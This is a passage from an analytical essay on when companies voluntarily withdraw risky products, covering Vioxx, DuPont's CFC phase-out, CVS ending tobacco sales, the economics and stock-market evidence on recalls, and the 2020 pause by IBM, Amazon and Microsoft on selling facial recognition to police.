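Critics start with the VIGOR results in 2000, after which Merck kept promoting Vioxx for four and a half years while denying that it had a heart problem. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter for playing down the heart attacks in its promotional material, and the finding did not appear on the drug's label until April 2002. The published VIGOR paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks. Merck said they had occurred after a preset cut-off date, but the journal's editors later complained that at least two authors had known about them before publication. In a December 2004 *Lancet* paper, Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials available by the end of 2000. They found that Vioxx had roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack,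 and that naproxen's protective effect was too small to explain the VIGOR results.

The critics' best point is that Merck never completed a large study designed to measure heart risk. If Merck believed the naproxen explanation, it could have used such a study to test it directly. The APPROVe trial resolved the question, but Merck had designed it to win approval for a new use of the drug. Without that commercial aim, the risk could have stayed in dispute for longer.

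Both sides are largely right, because they are judging different decisions. Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx in 2004 was quick and more voluntary than most, but its earlier conduct was poor. Withdrawing the drug in 2000 would have been hard to justify. In the VIGOR trial, 21 fewer patients had a severe gut complication on Vioxx, though there were 16 more heart attacks, and a doctor could reasonably have prescribed it to someone with a bad stomach and a healthy heart. Merck could still have put a prominent warning on the label in 2000 and started a trial of the drug's heart risks, both of which would have reduced its sales.

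The fall in Merck's share price is also an unreliable measure of how much the company gave up by withdrawing Vioxx. After APPROVe, any user who had a heart attack could have sued with Merck's own placebo trial as evidence, so continuing to sell the drug would have been far less profitable than usual. Merck had sold roughly $10 billion of Vioxx between VIGOR and the withdrawal, and in 2007 it paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits. On these figures, Merck seems to have had no obvious financial reason to stop earlier, though they don't establish whether the delay was profitable because they leave out legal fees and the costs of making and marketing the drug.

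Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx passes three of the four tests if the company is judged from September 2004, because it was voluntary, costly and permanent. It fails the test of acting early whichever starting date is used.

### DuPont and CFCs

DuPont took almost 14 years to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals it sold as Freon for refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The next year DuPont pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) used help from DuPont officials to trace how the company treated that pledge.

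At first DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research. Johnson Wax, one of its customers, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other consumer goods companies followed. These decisions put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up a trade group to oppose them and then cut funding for research on substitutes. It could partly defend this by citing the National Academy of Sciences, which had lowered its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%.

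British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year DuPont's own scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and the company endorsed international limits but still opposed rapid cuts. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, quotes the letter. Eleven days later an international panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

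A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. That may be true, but DuPont had already worked out the finances in 1986. The main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, partly because American producers had too much capacity after losing the aerosol market. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few other companies had the skill to make them.

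DuPont identified HFC-134a, the leading substitute for CFCs, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But customers would not pay several times more for it while cheap CFCs were on sale. If DuPont had switched alone, buyers would have gone to its rivals. DuPont could profit from the substitute only after an international limit on CFCs removed that problem.

The 1988 decision still carried some risk. The world market for CFCs was worth $2.7 billion a year, and replacements for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. One promising solvent had just poisoned laboratory animals. If DuPont had about a quarter of the market, its share was worth some $700 million a year, roughly 2% of its sales. The plan also earned DuPont less than it had hoped, because electronics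 companies learned to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning, and Congress taxed the windfall that CFC makers would have earned as supplies shrank.

DuPont's CFC phase-out went further than the law then required, since the 1987 Montreal Protocol called only for halving production. But the company expected stricter rules soon, and its vice-president for external affairs wanted it to announce first and take the credit. In January 1990 DuPont told Congress that ending CFCs by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. A year later, with its substitutes closer to market, it urged the EPA to go faster. The phase-out lasted, but it was late and only partly voluntary, and DuPont expected to gain from it.

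### CVS and tobacco

In February 2014 CVS, then called CVS Caremark, announced that its 7,600 American pharmacies would stop selling tobacco by October, making it the first national pharmacy chain to do so. No law required the change and no regulator was pressing for it. The American Pharmacists Association had urged pharmacies to stop selling tobacco in 2010 (Good Morning America, 2014).

CVS expected to lose about $2 billion in sales a year, made up of $1.5 billion of tobacco and $500 million of other things smokers bought on the same trip, according to Chain Store Age. The lost sales were 1.6% of its revenue and would reduce annual profit by 17 cents a share, or about 4%, before counting any benefits. (PBS reported 40%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) CVS left its five-year projections unchanged and said it had found other opportunities to make up the profit.

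Those opportunities lay in health care. CVS already made most of its money from running prescription drug plans for employers and insurers, as Medical Xpress (2014) reported, and it was opening clinics in its shops. Its chief medical officer, Troyen Brennan, expected the decision to help it make deals with doctors. He also wrote in a medical journal that a company promoting health should not contribute to deaths from tobacco. CVS therefore had both moral and commercial reasons for its decision, as Johnson & Johnson did in 1982. The shares rose within a week, according to Time's *CVS Reports Strong Quarter After Tobacco Ban Announcement* (2014), though the company had also just reported strong earnings.

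CVS does best of the five on freedom, and it has not resumed selling cigarettes. It does worst on earliness, since the US surgeon general had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Ending cigarette sales also removed little danger directly, because drugstores sold less than 4% of the country's cigarettes and smokers could buy them elsewhere.

### What separates the quick withdrawals from the slow ones

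| Product | First strong warning | Decision to stop | Delay | Sales at stake | Company's own substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely | August 1980 | September 1980 | 1 month | Under 1% of company sales | None |
| Tread+ | December 2018 | May 2021 | 2 years 5 months | $165 million in one quarter | None without its own recall |
| Vioxx | March 2000 | September 2004 | 4½ years | 11% of company sales | Arcoxia, not approved in the US |
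| CFCs | June 1974 | March 1988 | Nearly 14 years | Roughly 2% of company sales | In development |
| Tobacco at CVS | January 1964 | February 2014 | 50 years | 1.6% of company sales | None |

The amount of money at stake does not explain which companies acted faster. CFCs and tobacco were small parts of the business of the large companies that sold them, yet both companies took longer to act than Merck did with a drug that brought in a ninth of its sales.

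How easily the harm could be traced to the product explains more about how these firms acted. Toxic shock syndrome was rare and struck within days, so a cluster of cases among users of one brand stood out. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who sees one in an elderly arthritis patient has little reason to suspect the painkiller. Ozone loss was slower still, and nobody could trace a particular case of skin cancer to a can of Freon. When harm is hard to trace, a company can dispute it for years, sometimes sincerely.

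Firms' decisions also depended on who held the evidence. Procter & Gamble faced a government study that was about to name its product. Peloton had been collecting reports privately for more than two years, but it agreed to a recall within seven weeks of the child's death becoming public. Merck acted on its own data in 2004, but an outside safety board had also seen the results by then, so Merck could hardly have kept them secret.

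A substitute helped less often than the Tylenol case would suggest. Johnson & Johnson could sell caplets in place of capsules, at a similar price and under the same name. Procter & Gamble had nothing to replace Rely, yet it was the fastest of the five. DuPont had a substitute in its laboratory for a decade but did not switch, because the substitute could not compete until CFCs became scarce. Merck's similar drug, Arcoxia, was approved in 47 countries outside the United States, according to BioCentury's *Merck sales and marketing update* (2004), but it could not replace sales in Merck's largest market. A substitute seems to speed up a withdrawal when the company can sell it immediately for about the same profit, but one that works and earns less may make no difference.

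These explanations fit the five cases, but others would too. Rely differed from Vioxx in the size of its sales, the rarity of the illness, the pressure from the FDA and the benefit to the user. One pair of cases cannot show which of these differences mattered. All five companies eventually stopped selling their products, and some companies that never stopped may also have had small products, clear evidence and good substitutes.

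Even the order in the table depends on the date from which each delay is measured. Kohen writes that tampon makers were receiving anecdotal reports of illness from 1975. Counting from then would lengthen Procter & Gamble's delay from one month to five years. Counting from Peloton's disclosure of the child's death would shorten its delay to seven weeks. With both changes, Peloton would be the fastest of the five and Procter & Gamble would be slower than Merck.

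## When does pulling a risky product pay?

Researchers in economics and management have studied hundreds of recalls at a time, often by tracking the firms' share prices. Their results are easier to interpret once the firm's choice is written as a sum.

### The decision as an inequality

Suppose a firm learns that a product it sells is dangerous. If it keeps selling, someone may trace the harm to the product. The firm then has to pay damages and fines, and it loses brand capital, which is the value of future sales that depend on customers trusting its name. If it pulls the product, it pays for the recall and gives up the profit it would have made before a safe version was ready. For a firm that cares only about money, pulling pays when

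p × (L + B) > R + F

Here p is the chance that someone traces the harm to the product, L is the liability the firm would then face, B is the brand capital it would then lose, R is the cost of the recall and F is the profit forgone. The net sacrifice is the right side minus the left side, so pulling the product pays exactly when the net sacrifice is negative.

Take a hypothetical maker of pressure cookers that finds a lid can burst open. It expects to lose $60 million in liability and $140 million in brand capital if anyone traces the burns to the lid, and it puts the chance of that at 20%. A recall would cost $20 million, and the firm would forgo $30 million of profit while it redesigned the lid. Selling on has an expected loss of $40 million, and pulling costs $50 million, so the firm makes more money by selling on. It would need a chance of at least 25% to change its mind. Other changes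 could also flip the answer:

| Change to the example | Expected loss from selling on | Cost of pulling | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $50 million | Selling on |
| Chance of tracing rises to 30% | $60 million | $50 million | Pulling |
| Brand capital at risk rises to $240 million | $60 million | $50 million | Pulling |
| A substitute saves $20 million of the profit | $40 million | $30 million | Pulling |
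| The recall costs $40 million | $40 million | $70 million | Selling on |

The inequality leaves out the damage that a recall can do to the brand by telling customers about the hazard. If the announcement alone destroyed a quarter of the cooker maker's brand capital, pulling the product would cost $85 million, and the break-even chance would rise to 42.5%. A more valuable brand would then be a reason to keep quiet, because the firm would lose a quarter of the brand's value for certain by pulling the product and a fifth on average by continuing to sell it.

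Johnson & Johnson did not face that cost with Tylenol in October 1982, because the public already knew about the poisonings, but it did with its talc in the 1970s.

### A good name as a bond

Economists have a theory of why firms build up so much brand capital. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked why a seller would supply good quality if buyers could not check it before paying and no court would enforce the promise. Such a seller can cut quality, charge the full price once and keep the savings, but in their model every customer then hears about it and stops buying.

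If the price only just covers the cost of good quality, the firm loses nothing when its customers leave, so it cheats. It stays honest only if the price is far enough above cost that its future profit is worth more than the one-time windfall from cheating. At an interest rate of r, an extra profit of H a year for ever is worth H/r today, and a windfall of W at the end of the first year is worth W/(1 + r). Honesty pays when W is less than H × (1 + r)/r. At 5% interest, a firm that earns an extra $1 million a year from being trusted will cheat only for a windfall above $21 million. At 20%, which might be the rate for a firm desperate for cash, it will cheat for anything above $6 million.

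The extra profit attracts competitors, but they can't win customers by cutting prices, since buyers take a low price as a sign of low quality. Instead, they spend money on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as advertising, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral, because a firm that cheats its customers loses the value of the name it spent money to build.

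Managers in the model don't value honesty for its own sake, so the theory could explain a recall like Tylenol's without referring to Johnson & Johnson's credo. The theory also implies that competition on price alone is bad for safety when buyers can't see the hazard, because it removes the profit that a firm would lose by being dishonest.

The assumption that every customer finds out is the weakest part of the theory when the product is dangerous. Klein and Leffler's example of a quality that is hard to specify in a contract is the taste of a hamburger, which the customer discovers at the first bite. The heart attacks among Vioxx users were much harder to trace to the drug. If only one case of cheating in ten came to light, the bond would have to be about ten times as large to have the same effect. MacLeod compared ways of enforcing incomplete contracts and found that the efficiency of this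 one depends heavily on the kind of good sold.

The bond also fails when everyone knows which year will be the firm's last. No price premium can keep the firm honest in that year, so customers will pay only the price of a low-quality product. The firm then has nothing to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Heavy debt can have a similar but weaker effect, because managers whose firm may be bankrupt next year have less reason to protect sales in the year after.

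Jovanovic, in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, estimated the size of the bond by fitting a related model to recalls and share prices. Reputation made up 8.3% of a firm's value. Jovanovic proposes a tax on recalls, combined with a steady subsidy, to make firms try harder to avoid defects. This works in the model, where a defect automatically leads to a recall. If firms can choose whether to recall, the tax would add to R and give them another reason to keep selling.

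### Car recalls and share prices

Most tests of the theory are event studies, which estimate how news affects a firm's value from unusual movements in its share price. Bromiley and Marcus (1989) used a simple version in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* to study American car recalls. Over the 229 trading days ending 16 days before a recall, the shares gained an average of about 0.07% a day. On the day the Wall Street Journal reported the recall and the day before, they fell by an average of 0.25% a day. The abnormal return was therefore about −0.32% a day, or −0.64% over the two days. For Ford, worth $4.2 billion in January 1981, that would be a loss of $27 million.

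Researchers can learn almost nothing from a single recall. Bromiley and Marcus's figures imply that an individual car maker's shares typically moved by about 2% on an ordinary day. At Ford that was $84 million, which would hide a $27 million loss. On 64% of the recall days, the newspaper also carried other stories about the same company. Averaging over many recalls removes much of this noise.

The change in share price when a firm announces a recall leaves out any loss that investors already expected. If they thought the recall was 90% likely, the announcement accounts for only the last tenth of the loss. Bromiley and Marcus found 147 major recalls in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, and kept only the 91 that their newspaper source had not foreshadowed in the previous year or so.

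*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) started the argument. Jarrell and Peltzman studied drug and car recalls, including 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981. Car makers' shares did 0.81% worse than expected from the day before a recall to the day after. In both industries, they concluded, shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products, about twelve times as much on one later reading of their estimates. Competitors lost money too. If Jarrell and Peltzman were right, firms had a strong reason to avoid defects even without a regulator.

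Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls. After correcting what they considered errors in the data, they found little sign that recalls reduced share prices. Bromiley and Marcus found a fall much like Jarrell and Peltzman's, but the shares more than recovered on the sixth and seventh days after the announcement, when they gained 1.11% more than usual. The gain on the sixth day was too large to be ordinary noise. But the method compares a share's return with its own average and doesn't adjust for the market's movement that day, so a rising market may have contributed.

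The loss was statistically significant only in 1977–78, when NHTSA was enforcing the recall law vigorously, and averaged 0.73% a day over the two days. The timing suggests that investors feared recalls most when the regulator was strict, and that market losses reinforced regulation rather than replacing it. But in those years Chrysler was also nearing bankruptcy, and Ford was in the news over its Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank.

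Later evidence on cars tends to support the sceptics. Stephan's *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* covers 201 American recalls between 1980 and 2016 and finds no significant effect within two or five days of the announcement. Food recalls seem to affect share prices more. Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls* describes a study in which producers' shares fell by an average of 0.63% within five days, and by 1.15% when the meat was a health hazard. American manufacturers recall cars several hundred times a year, so investors may have learned to treat an ordinary car recall as routine.

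### The Pinto's sums

Bromiley and Marcus also asked whether a fall of this size would deter a company from selling a defective car. They used estimates, in 1981 dollars, for the Pinto, of which Ford recalled 1.5 million in 1978. Fixing the fuel tank before sale would have cost $11 to $23 a car. Ford had rushed the Pinto out in 38 months instead of the usual 43, and Bromiley and Marcus valued the early launch at $12 million to $20 million of profit. After subtracting $24 million to $34 million for lawsuits, they concluded that Ford would have gained $5.3 million to $21 million from the defect without a recall.

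The direct cost of the recall was between $34 million and $151 million. At that cost, the defect was profitable only if the chance of a recall was below about 15%. Using the average share-price loss of $27 million instead of the direct cost, the break-even chance was 20% on the low estimate of the gain and 79% on the high one. The true chance was probably lower. NHTSA requested 29 recalls between 1981 and 1987, but only seven of those requests led to any recall, and most defects never prompted a request.

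The calculation suggests that a fall in the share price need not be a deterrent, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The $27 million is the loss from an average recall, in a sample that counted any Ford recall of more than 20,000 cars. A recall of 1.5 million would surely have cost shareholders more. The result also depends on how the lawsuit figures are combined with the savings. Bromiley and Marcus paired high savings with high damages and low savings with low damages. Pairing low savings with high damages turns Ford's gain into a loss of $4.7 million, in which case lawsuits alone would have made the defect unprofitable.

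### Tylenol, air crashes and the cost to rivals

Tylenol is better evidence than cars for the idea that a brand name works as a bond. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that the stock market loss after the 1982 poisonings far exceeded the direct costs, even after allowing for losses shared by other painkiller makers. People later poisoned several other brands, and Tylenol again in 1986, but only the Tylenol case brought a significant loss. Mitchell attributed the difference to the other brands' much smaller brand capital.

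Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992), in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, estimated that Johnson & Johnson lost 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. That is 46 times the $50 million after-tax charge for the recall and nearly twice the roughly $1.25 billion value of the whole Tylenol brand, using the margin assumed earlier. Investors may have feared for the company's other products. But the shares were back above their old price within six weeks, so the 29% loss must be largely gains they missed while the rest of the market rose. The longer the period over which researchers measure missed gains, the more unrelated news affects the estimate.

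Tylenol also fits the theory awkwardly because Johnson & Johnson had not cheated anyone. Air crashes allow a cleaner test. *Brand Names* (Maloney 1999) describes a study by Maloney and Mitchell that separated crashes that were arguably the airline's fault from the rest. Share prices fell more for the airlines at fault, and little or not at all for the others. Insurance premiums rose in the same pattern, but by less than the shares fell, and Maloney and Mitchell attributed the difference to damage to the airline's brand name. Investors therefore seem able to distinguish bad luck from carelessness, at least with help from crash investigators.

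Dowdell and colleagues mainly studied the packaging rules that followed the poisonings. Shares in 28 other drug companies fell little after the deaths in Chicago, but lost an average of $310 million a company, or $8.68 billion in all, while the government was preparing the rules. That total seems too large to be explained by better packaging alone. At a 10% return, it is equivalent to about $870 million a year, enough to seal some 36 billion packages a year at the 2.4 cents each that Burke estimated for Tylenol's new seals. That is more than 150 packages for every American. Investors may have expected further regulation, or the estimate may include other news about the industry. If even a small part of the loss was real, a hazard in one company's product can cost its rivals a lot of money, which the first company's inequality does not include.

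### Do investors punish an early recall?

The risk of a fall in its share price gives a firm a reason to prevent hazards, but a much weaker reason to reveal them, because the price falls when the firm announces the hazard. A firm that already has a dangerous product has a financial reason to act early only if it would lose more by waiting.

Chen, Ganesan and Liu published the best-known test in 2009, using recalls announced through the CPSC from 1996 to 2007. They compared firms that acted proactively, generally before any reports of harm, with firms that were more passive. Share prices fell further after the proactive recalls, regardless of the type of firm or product. They suggested that investors see a prompt recall as a sign of a severe problem because they assume a firm would act so fast only if it expected large losses otherwise.

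Another explanation is that a passive recall often follows months of complaints, so investors may already have marked the shares down before the announcement. An early recall surprises them, and the whole loss shows up at once. If so, the cautious firm loses no more in total than the slow one. Under either explanation, the result is discouraging for a chief executive who watches the share price on the day of the announcement.

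Newer work on medical devices found the opposite. In *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (2023), Darby, Ketchen and colleagues used 2,144 recalls to study how long firms took to act after learning of a defect. Firms whose chief executives owned company shares often delayed, and the delay made the stock market penalty bigger, according to Gies College of Business' *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing* (2023).

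The two studies are compatible. They cover different products under different regulators, and a firm can be slow to act on a defect even if it recalls the device before anyone is hurt. But recall data can't fully support Mukherjee's conclusion, because they leave out firms that waited and never had to recall. Suppose a prompt recall costs 1% of a firm's value and a late one 1.5%, but half the firms that wait never have to recall. Waiting then costs 0.75% on average, less than a prompt recall, although every late recall in the data looks like a mistake. Executives with a lot of their own money in the company may be misjudging the odds, or they may know about the cases that researchers can't see.

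Customers may also reward a company for pulling a risky product. Siomkos and Kurzbard (1994), in *The Hidden Crisis in Product-harm Crisis Management*, gave 384 American consumers invented stories about a hair dryer that gave electric shocks or an apple juice that might be poisonous. Depending on the version, the company denied responsibility, recalled the product under orders, recalled it voluntarily, or went further with measures such as free samples and wide publicity. Participants rated how much the episode would put them off the company's other products, on a scale where 7 meant not at all.

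For the hair-drier, the average was 2.35 after a denial, 2.67 after a voluntary recall and 3.06 after the most generous response. These differences were only weakly significant, and for the juice the response made no clear difference to future purchases. The company's existing reputation mattered more than its response. People rated the juice as equally dangerous after a denial and a voluntary recall, and as most dangerous after a recall ordered by the authorities. So customers gave some credit for candour, but not enough for a company to count on being rewarded for it.

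The studies offer little evidence that markets reward caution. They do show that investors can punish a company with a valuable brand when the public learns of a hazard, and may punish it more if it is found to have waited to act. That threat gives a company little reason to pull a product if it thinks the public will never learn of the hazard.

### Executive pay and other pressures

Researchers have also studied which kinds of firm have more recalls. Of the factors they examined, executive pay has the most direct link to the inequality. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price. The executive gains if the share price rises, but the option becomes worthless if it falls, so options reward gambles more than shares do. In *Throwing caution to the wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) argued that this makes chief executives less careful about safety, and found that firms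 that paid a larger share of the chief executive's income in options were more likely to have a recall. According to a summary by the NC State ERM Initiative, the link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives.

Pressure to meet profit targets seems to have a similar effect. In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that firms they suspected of changing their operations, rather than just their accounting, to reach earnings targets were more likely to recall products. Such firms typically cut spending on maintenance or research just before the end of a quarter. The saving is visible immediately, but a defect may take years to appear, and the manager may have left by then.

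A firm can have many recalls because it makes many dangerous products or because it is quick to take them back, so the recall counts in these results are not clear evidence about restraint. In a review of the marketing research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that scholars have treated recalls both as a result of short-sighted management and as a sign of whether a firm learns.

Research on chief executives' tenure shows how much the interpretation of recalls matters. *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* reports that, in 25 years of data on consumer products, newly appointed chief executives were more likely to announce a recall. The researchers took more recalls to mean more willingness to act. One of them, quoted by Carrier Management (2022), gave Peloton's John Foley as an example of a long-serving chief executive who hesitated because he knew he would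 take the blame. A newcomer can blame a predecessor, but boards often replace a chief executive when a company is in trouble, so newcomers may also have inherited more defects.

The same difficulty affects research on lobbying. Giannetti and Srinivasan (2022), in *Corporate lobbying and product recalls*, linked lobbying by medical device makers to less emphasis on safety and more recalls. In the car industry, by contrast, companies lobby partly to avoid recalls, and the Strategic Management Society's *Thinking of lobbying to cut costs of recalls* describes evidence that this works. The study's results, from 3,747 recall observations between 2008 and 2022, also supported the researchers' expectation that manufacturers would lobby less about recalls when their own were getting bad publicity, for fear of looking hypocritical.

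Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher presents every manager with the same defect. In one described by Today's Medical Developments (2018), managers from the medical device industry decided whether to recall a product. Some hesitated until they understood the root cause of the defect. Understanding the cause can reduce the cost of the recall, and waiting is sensible if only one batch is affected, since the firm can then leave the rest on sale. But it also means that a firm may be slowest to act on the hazards it understands least.

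### Products that never went on sale

Every study described so far concerns a product already on sale. Before launch, the maker of pressure cookers would have no units to take back and no defect to admit, so it would give up only the $30 million of profit while it fixed the lid, less than the $40 million it could expect to lose by selling. A company might therefore be willing to delay a cooker's launch but refuse to recall the same cooker once it was on sale.

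The advantage is smaller than it looks if a rival can take the market during the delay. Bromiley and Marcus assumed that Ford would have lost 95,000 Pinto sales by taking the usual 43 months to develop the car, and that none of those buyers would have waited. A company may also know less about the risk before launch, when nobody has been hurt and it has to guess the chance of harm. Its managers may find it easier to give up a profit they have never had than one already in the budget, but recall data can't show whether this is true.

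Share prices are not much help with withheld products either. An event study needs an announcement, and a firm that quietly shelves a dangerous product makes none. If the firm does announce its decision, investors learn at the same time what it has built and that it will not sell the product, so any change in the share price could be a response to either.

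## Why did technology firms stop selling facial recognition to police, and did it last?

Between 8 and 11 June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced that they would not sell facial recognition to American police, at least temporarily. No regulator had asked them to, and police could lawfully use the technology almost everywhere in the country. Rely and Vioxx put their buyers at risk, whereas facial recognition bought by a police department can send a wrongly identified stranger to jail. Klein and Leffler's bond, in which customers punish a bad product by leaving, is therefore weak in such a market.

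Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of measurements called a template, then scores how closely two templates match, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). A phone compares its owner's face with one stored template, but police investigators usually run a "one-to-many" search, which compares a suspect's photograph with a database of mugshots or licence photos. The best match may be a stranger who looks similar, and a bigger database contains more lookalikes.

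### Two years of pressure

*Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, provided the best-known evidence of bias. The study tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Face++ that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

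These error rates measure how often the products misjudged a person's sex, not how often a police search would misidentify someone. Still, outsiders using public photographs had found a large failure in products already on sale. A follow-up study found a similar gap in Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, and Amazon called the study misleading. Deborah Raji, one of the study's researchers, later accused Amazon of spending millions to fix the problem while denying that it existed, according to AI Business.

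In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition as police use it, by comparing photographs of members of Congress with a database of mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 of them (Washington Examiner, *Tech giants back off from providing facial recognition to police*). Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress, so the software wrongly matched about one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the rest. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default setting, which reported any match scoring at least 80%, and that police should set a stricter threshold. The objection was fair, but police could also leave the default in place.

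The ACLU and dozens of other groups had asked Amazon in May 2018 to stop selling the technology to governments, and the next year they asked Google and Microsoft too. Amazon and Microsoft refused, according to Crockford and Takei, who worked on the ACLU's campaign. Amazon employees also asked the company to scale the project back (Tech Newsday, *Amazon Extends Ban On Facial Recognition Tool For Police Use*, 2021). Shareholders voted down a proposal to limit sales. They voted on more proposals about Rekognition and surveillance on 27 May 2020 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*).

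In early 2020, months before it suspended police use of Rekognition, Amazon seemed to be preparing to keep selling the software to police. Andy Jassy, who ran its cloud computing division, AWS, defended police use of it that February, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. Amazon later told shareholders that in early 2020 it had also consulted police customers and civil society groups and rewritten its legal terms for law enforcement.

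Google had already said at the end of 2018 that it would not offer facial recognition as a general-purpose service while it worked through "the policy and technical issues at stake", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Technology firms come under scrutiny for ties to law enforcement*. Google did not support a ban, but it withheld a product that its rivals were selling, about 18 months before they changed course. Microsoft refused at least one sale in this period, to a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition for its body and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

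### Four days in June

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress on 8 June that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights".

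| Company | What it gave up | What it left open | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | General-purpose facial recognition, for all customers | Existing clients; possibly custom systems | No end date |
| Amazon | Police use of its facial recognition | Groups searching for trafficked or missing people; possibly federal agencies | One year |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | Federal agencies and foreign police | Until a national law |

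IBM withdrew its product, while Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs only to police, much as some AI developers later refused certain military uses. IBM would not tell AI Business what it meant by "general purpose" facial recognition. It planned to keep supporting existing clients, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Amazon was equally vague about who counted as "police", since it had pitched Rekognition to the FBI and to the immigration agency, ICE.

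### How much money was at stake

IBM's facial recognition business "did not generate significant revenue", according to a CNBC report quoted in Security Boulevard's *IBM Jumps on BLM Bus, Drops Failing Facial Biz* (2020). Verdict explained that IBM could not match its rivals' collections of images, and that growth was likely to slow as the technology became a commodity. IBM had also removed the face features from its public programming interface in September 2019, nine months before Krishna's letter. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had made its decisions over months, The Express Tribune reported. So IBM had probably decided to leave the business, or most of it, before the protests gave it an occasion to announce the decision.

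IBM's announcement still mattered. Stephanie Hare, an independent researcher quoted by Computer Weekly, pointed out that technology companies routinely drop unprofitable products without writing to Congress about it. Evan Selinger, a philosopher quoted by Consumer Reports, similarly said that IBM's financial sacrifice was open to question but that its decision put pressure on others.

Amazon published no figure for its police sales, but one customer's bill allows a rough estimate. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for its Rekognition searches. If all 18,000 or so American police agencies had paid the same, Amazon would have earned about $1.5 million a year. Large city forces would have searched far more often, but even a hundred times that amount would have been only 0.04% of Amazon's 2020 revenue of $386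 billion. The moratorium also put some future revenue at risk, since police sales might have grown or helped Amazon win bigger cloud contracts from cities.

Microsoft gave up only possible future sales. When Smith made the pledge, he said the company did not sell facial recognition to American police departments (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

None of these figures includes what the companies would have lost by continuing to sell to police. In June 2020, a firm that defended those sales risked a fight with its own engineers, who were expensive to replace, and with customers who had never bought facial recognition. On balance, stopping probably cost each of the three companies close to nothing and may have left them better off.

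### What became of the promises

Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021 without giving a reason, according to Computer Weekly. The pause was still in the AWS service terms in 2026, but it applies only when "police departments" use the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons.

The same terms contain four rules for a "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. For example, a trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. If the moratorium covered every such agency, these rules would apply to no one. Amazon may be keeping them for when the moratorium ends, or it may not count bodies like the FBI as police departments.

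In January 2024, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition software. Neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the FBI was using the facial recognition features, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Rekognition can also identify objects in images and video, so the project does not prove that Amazon broke its moratorium on police use of facial recognition.

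In Britain, a former Amazon employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a 2024 employment case that the company had sold the technology to British police, and that the Police National Database had run it on millions of mugshots. Amazon denied breaking the moratorium, but in its first response it had stressed that the moratorium was not a legal obligation, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Biometric Update had not been able to verify Forrest's documents.

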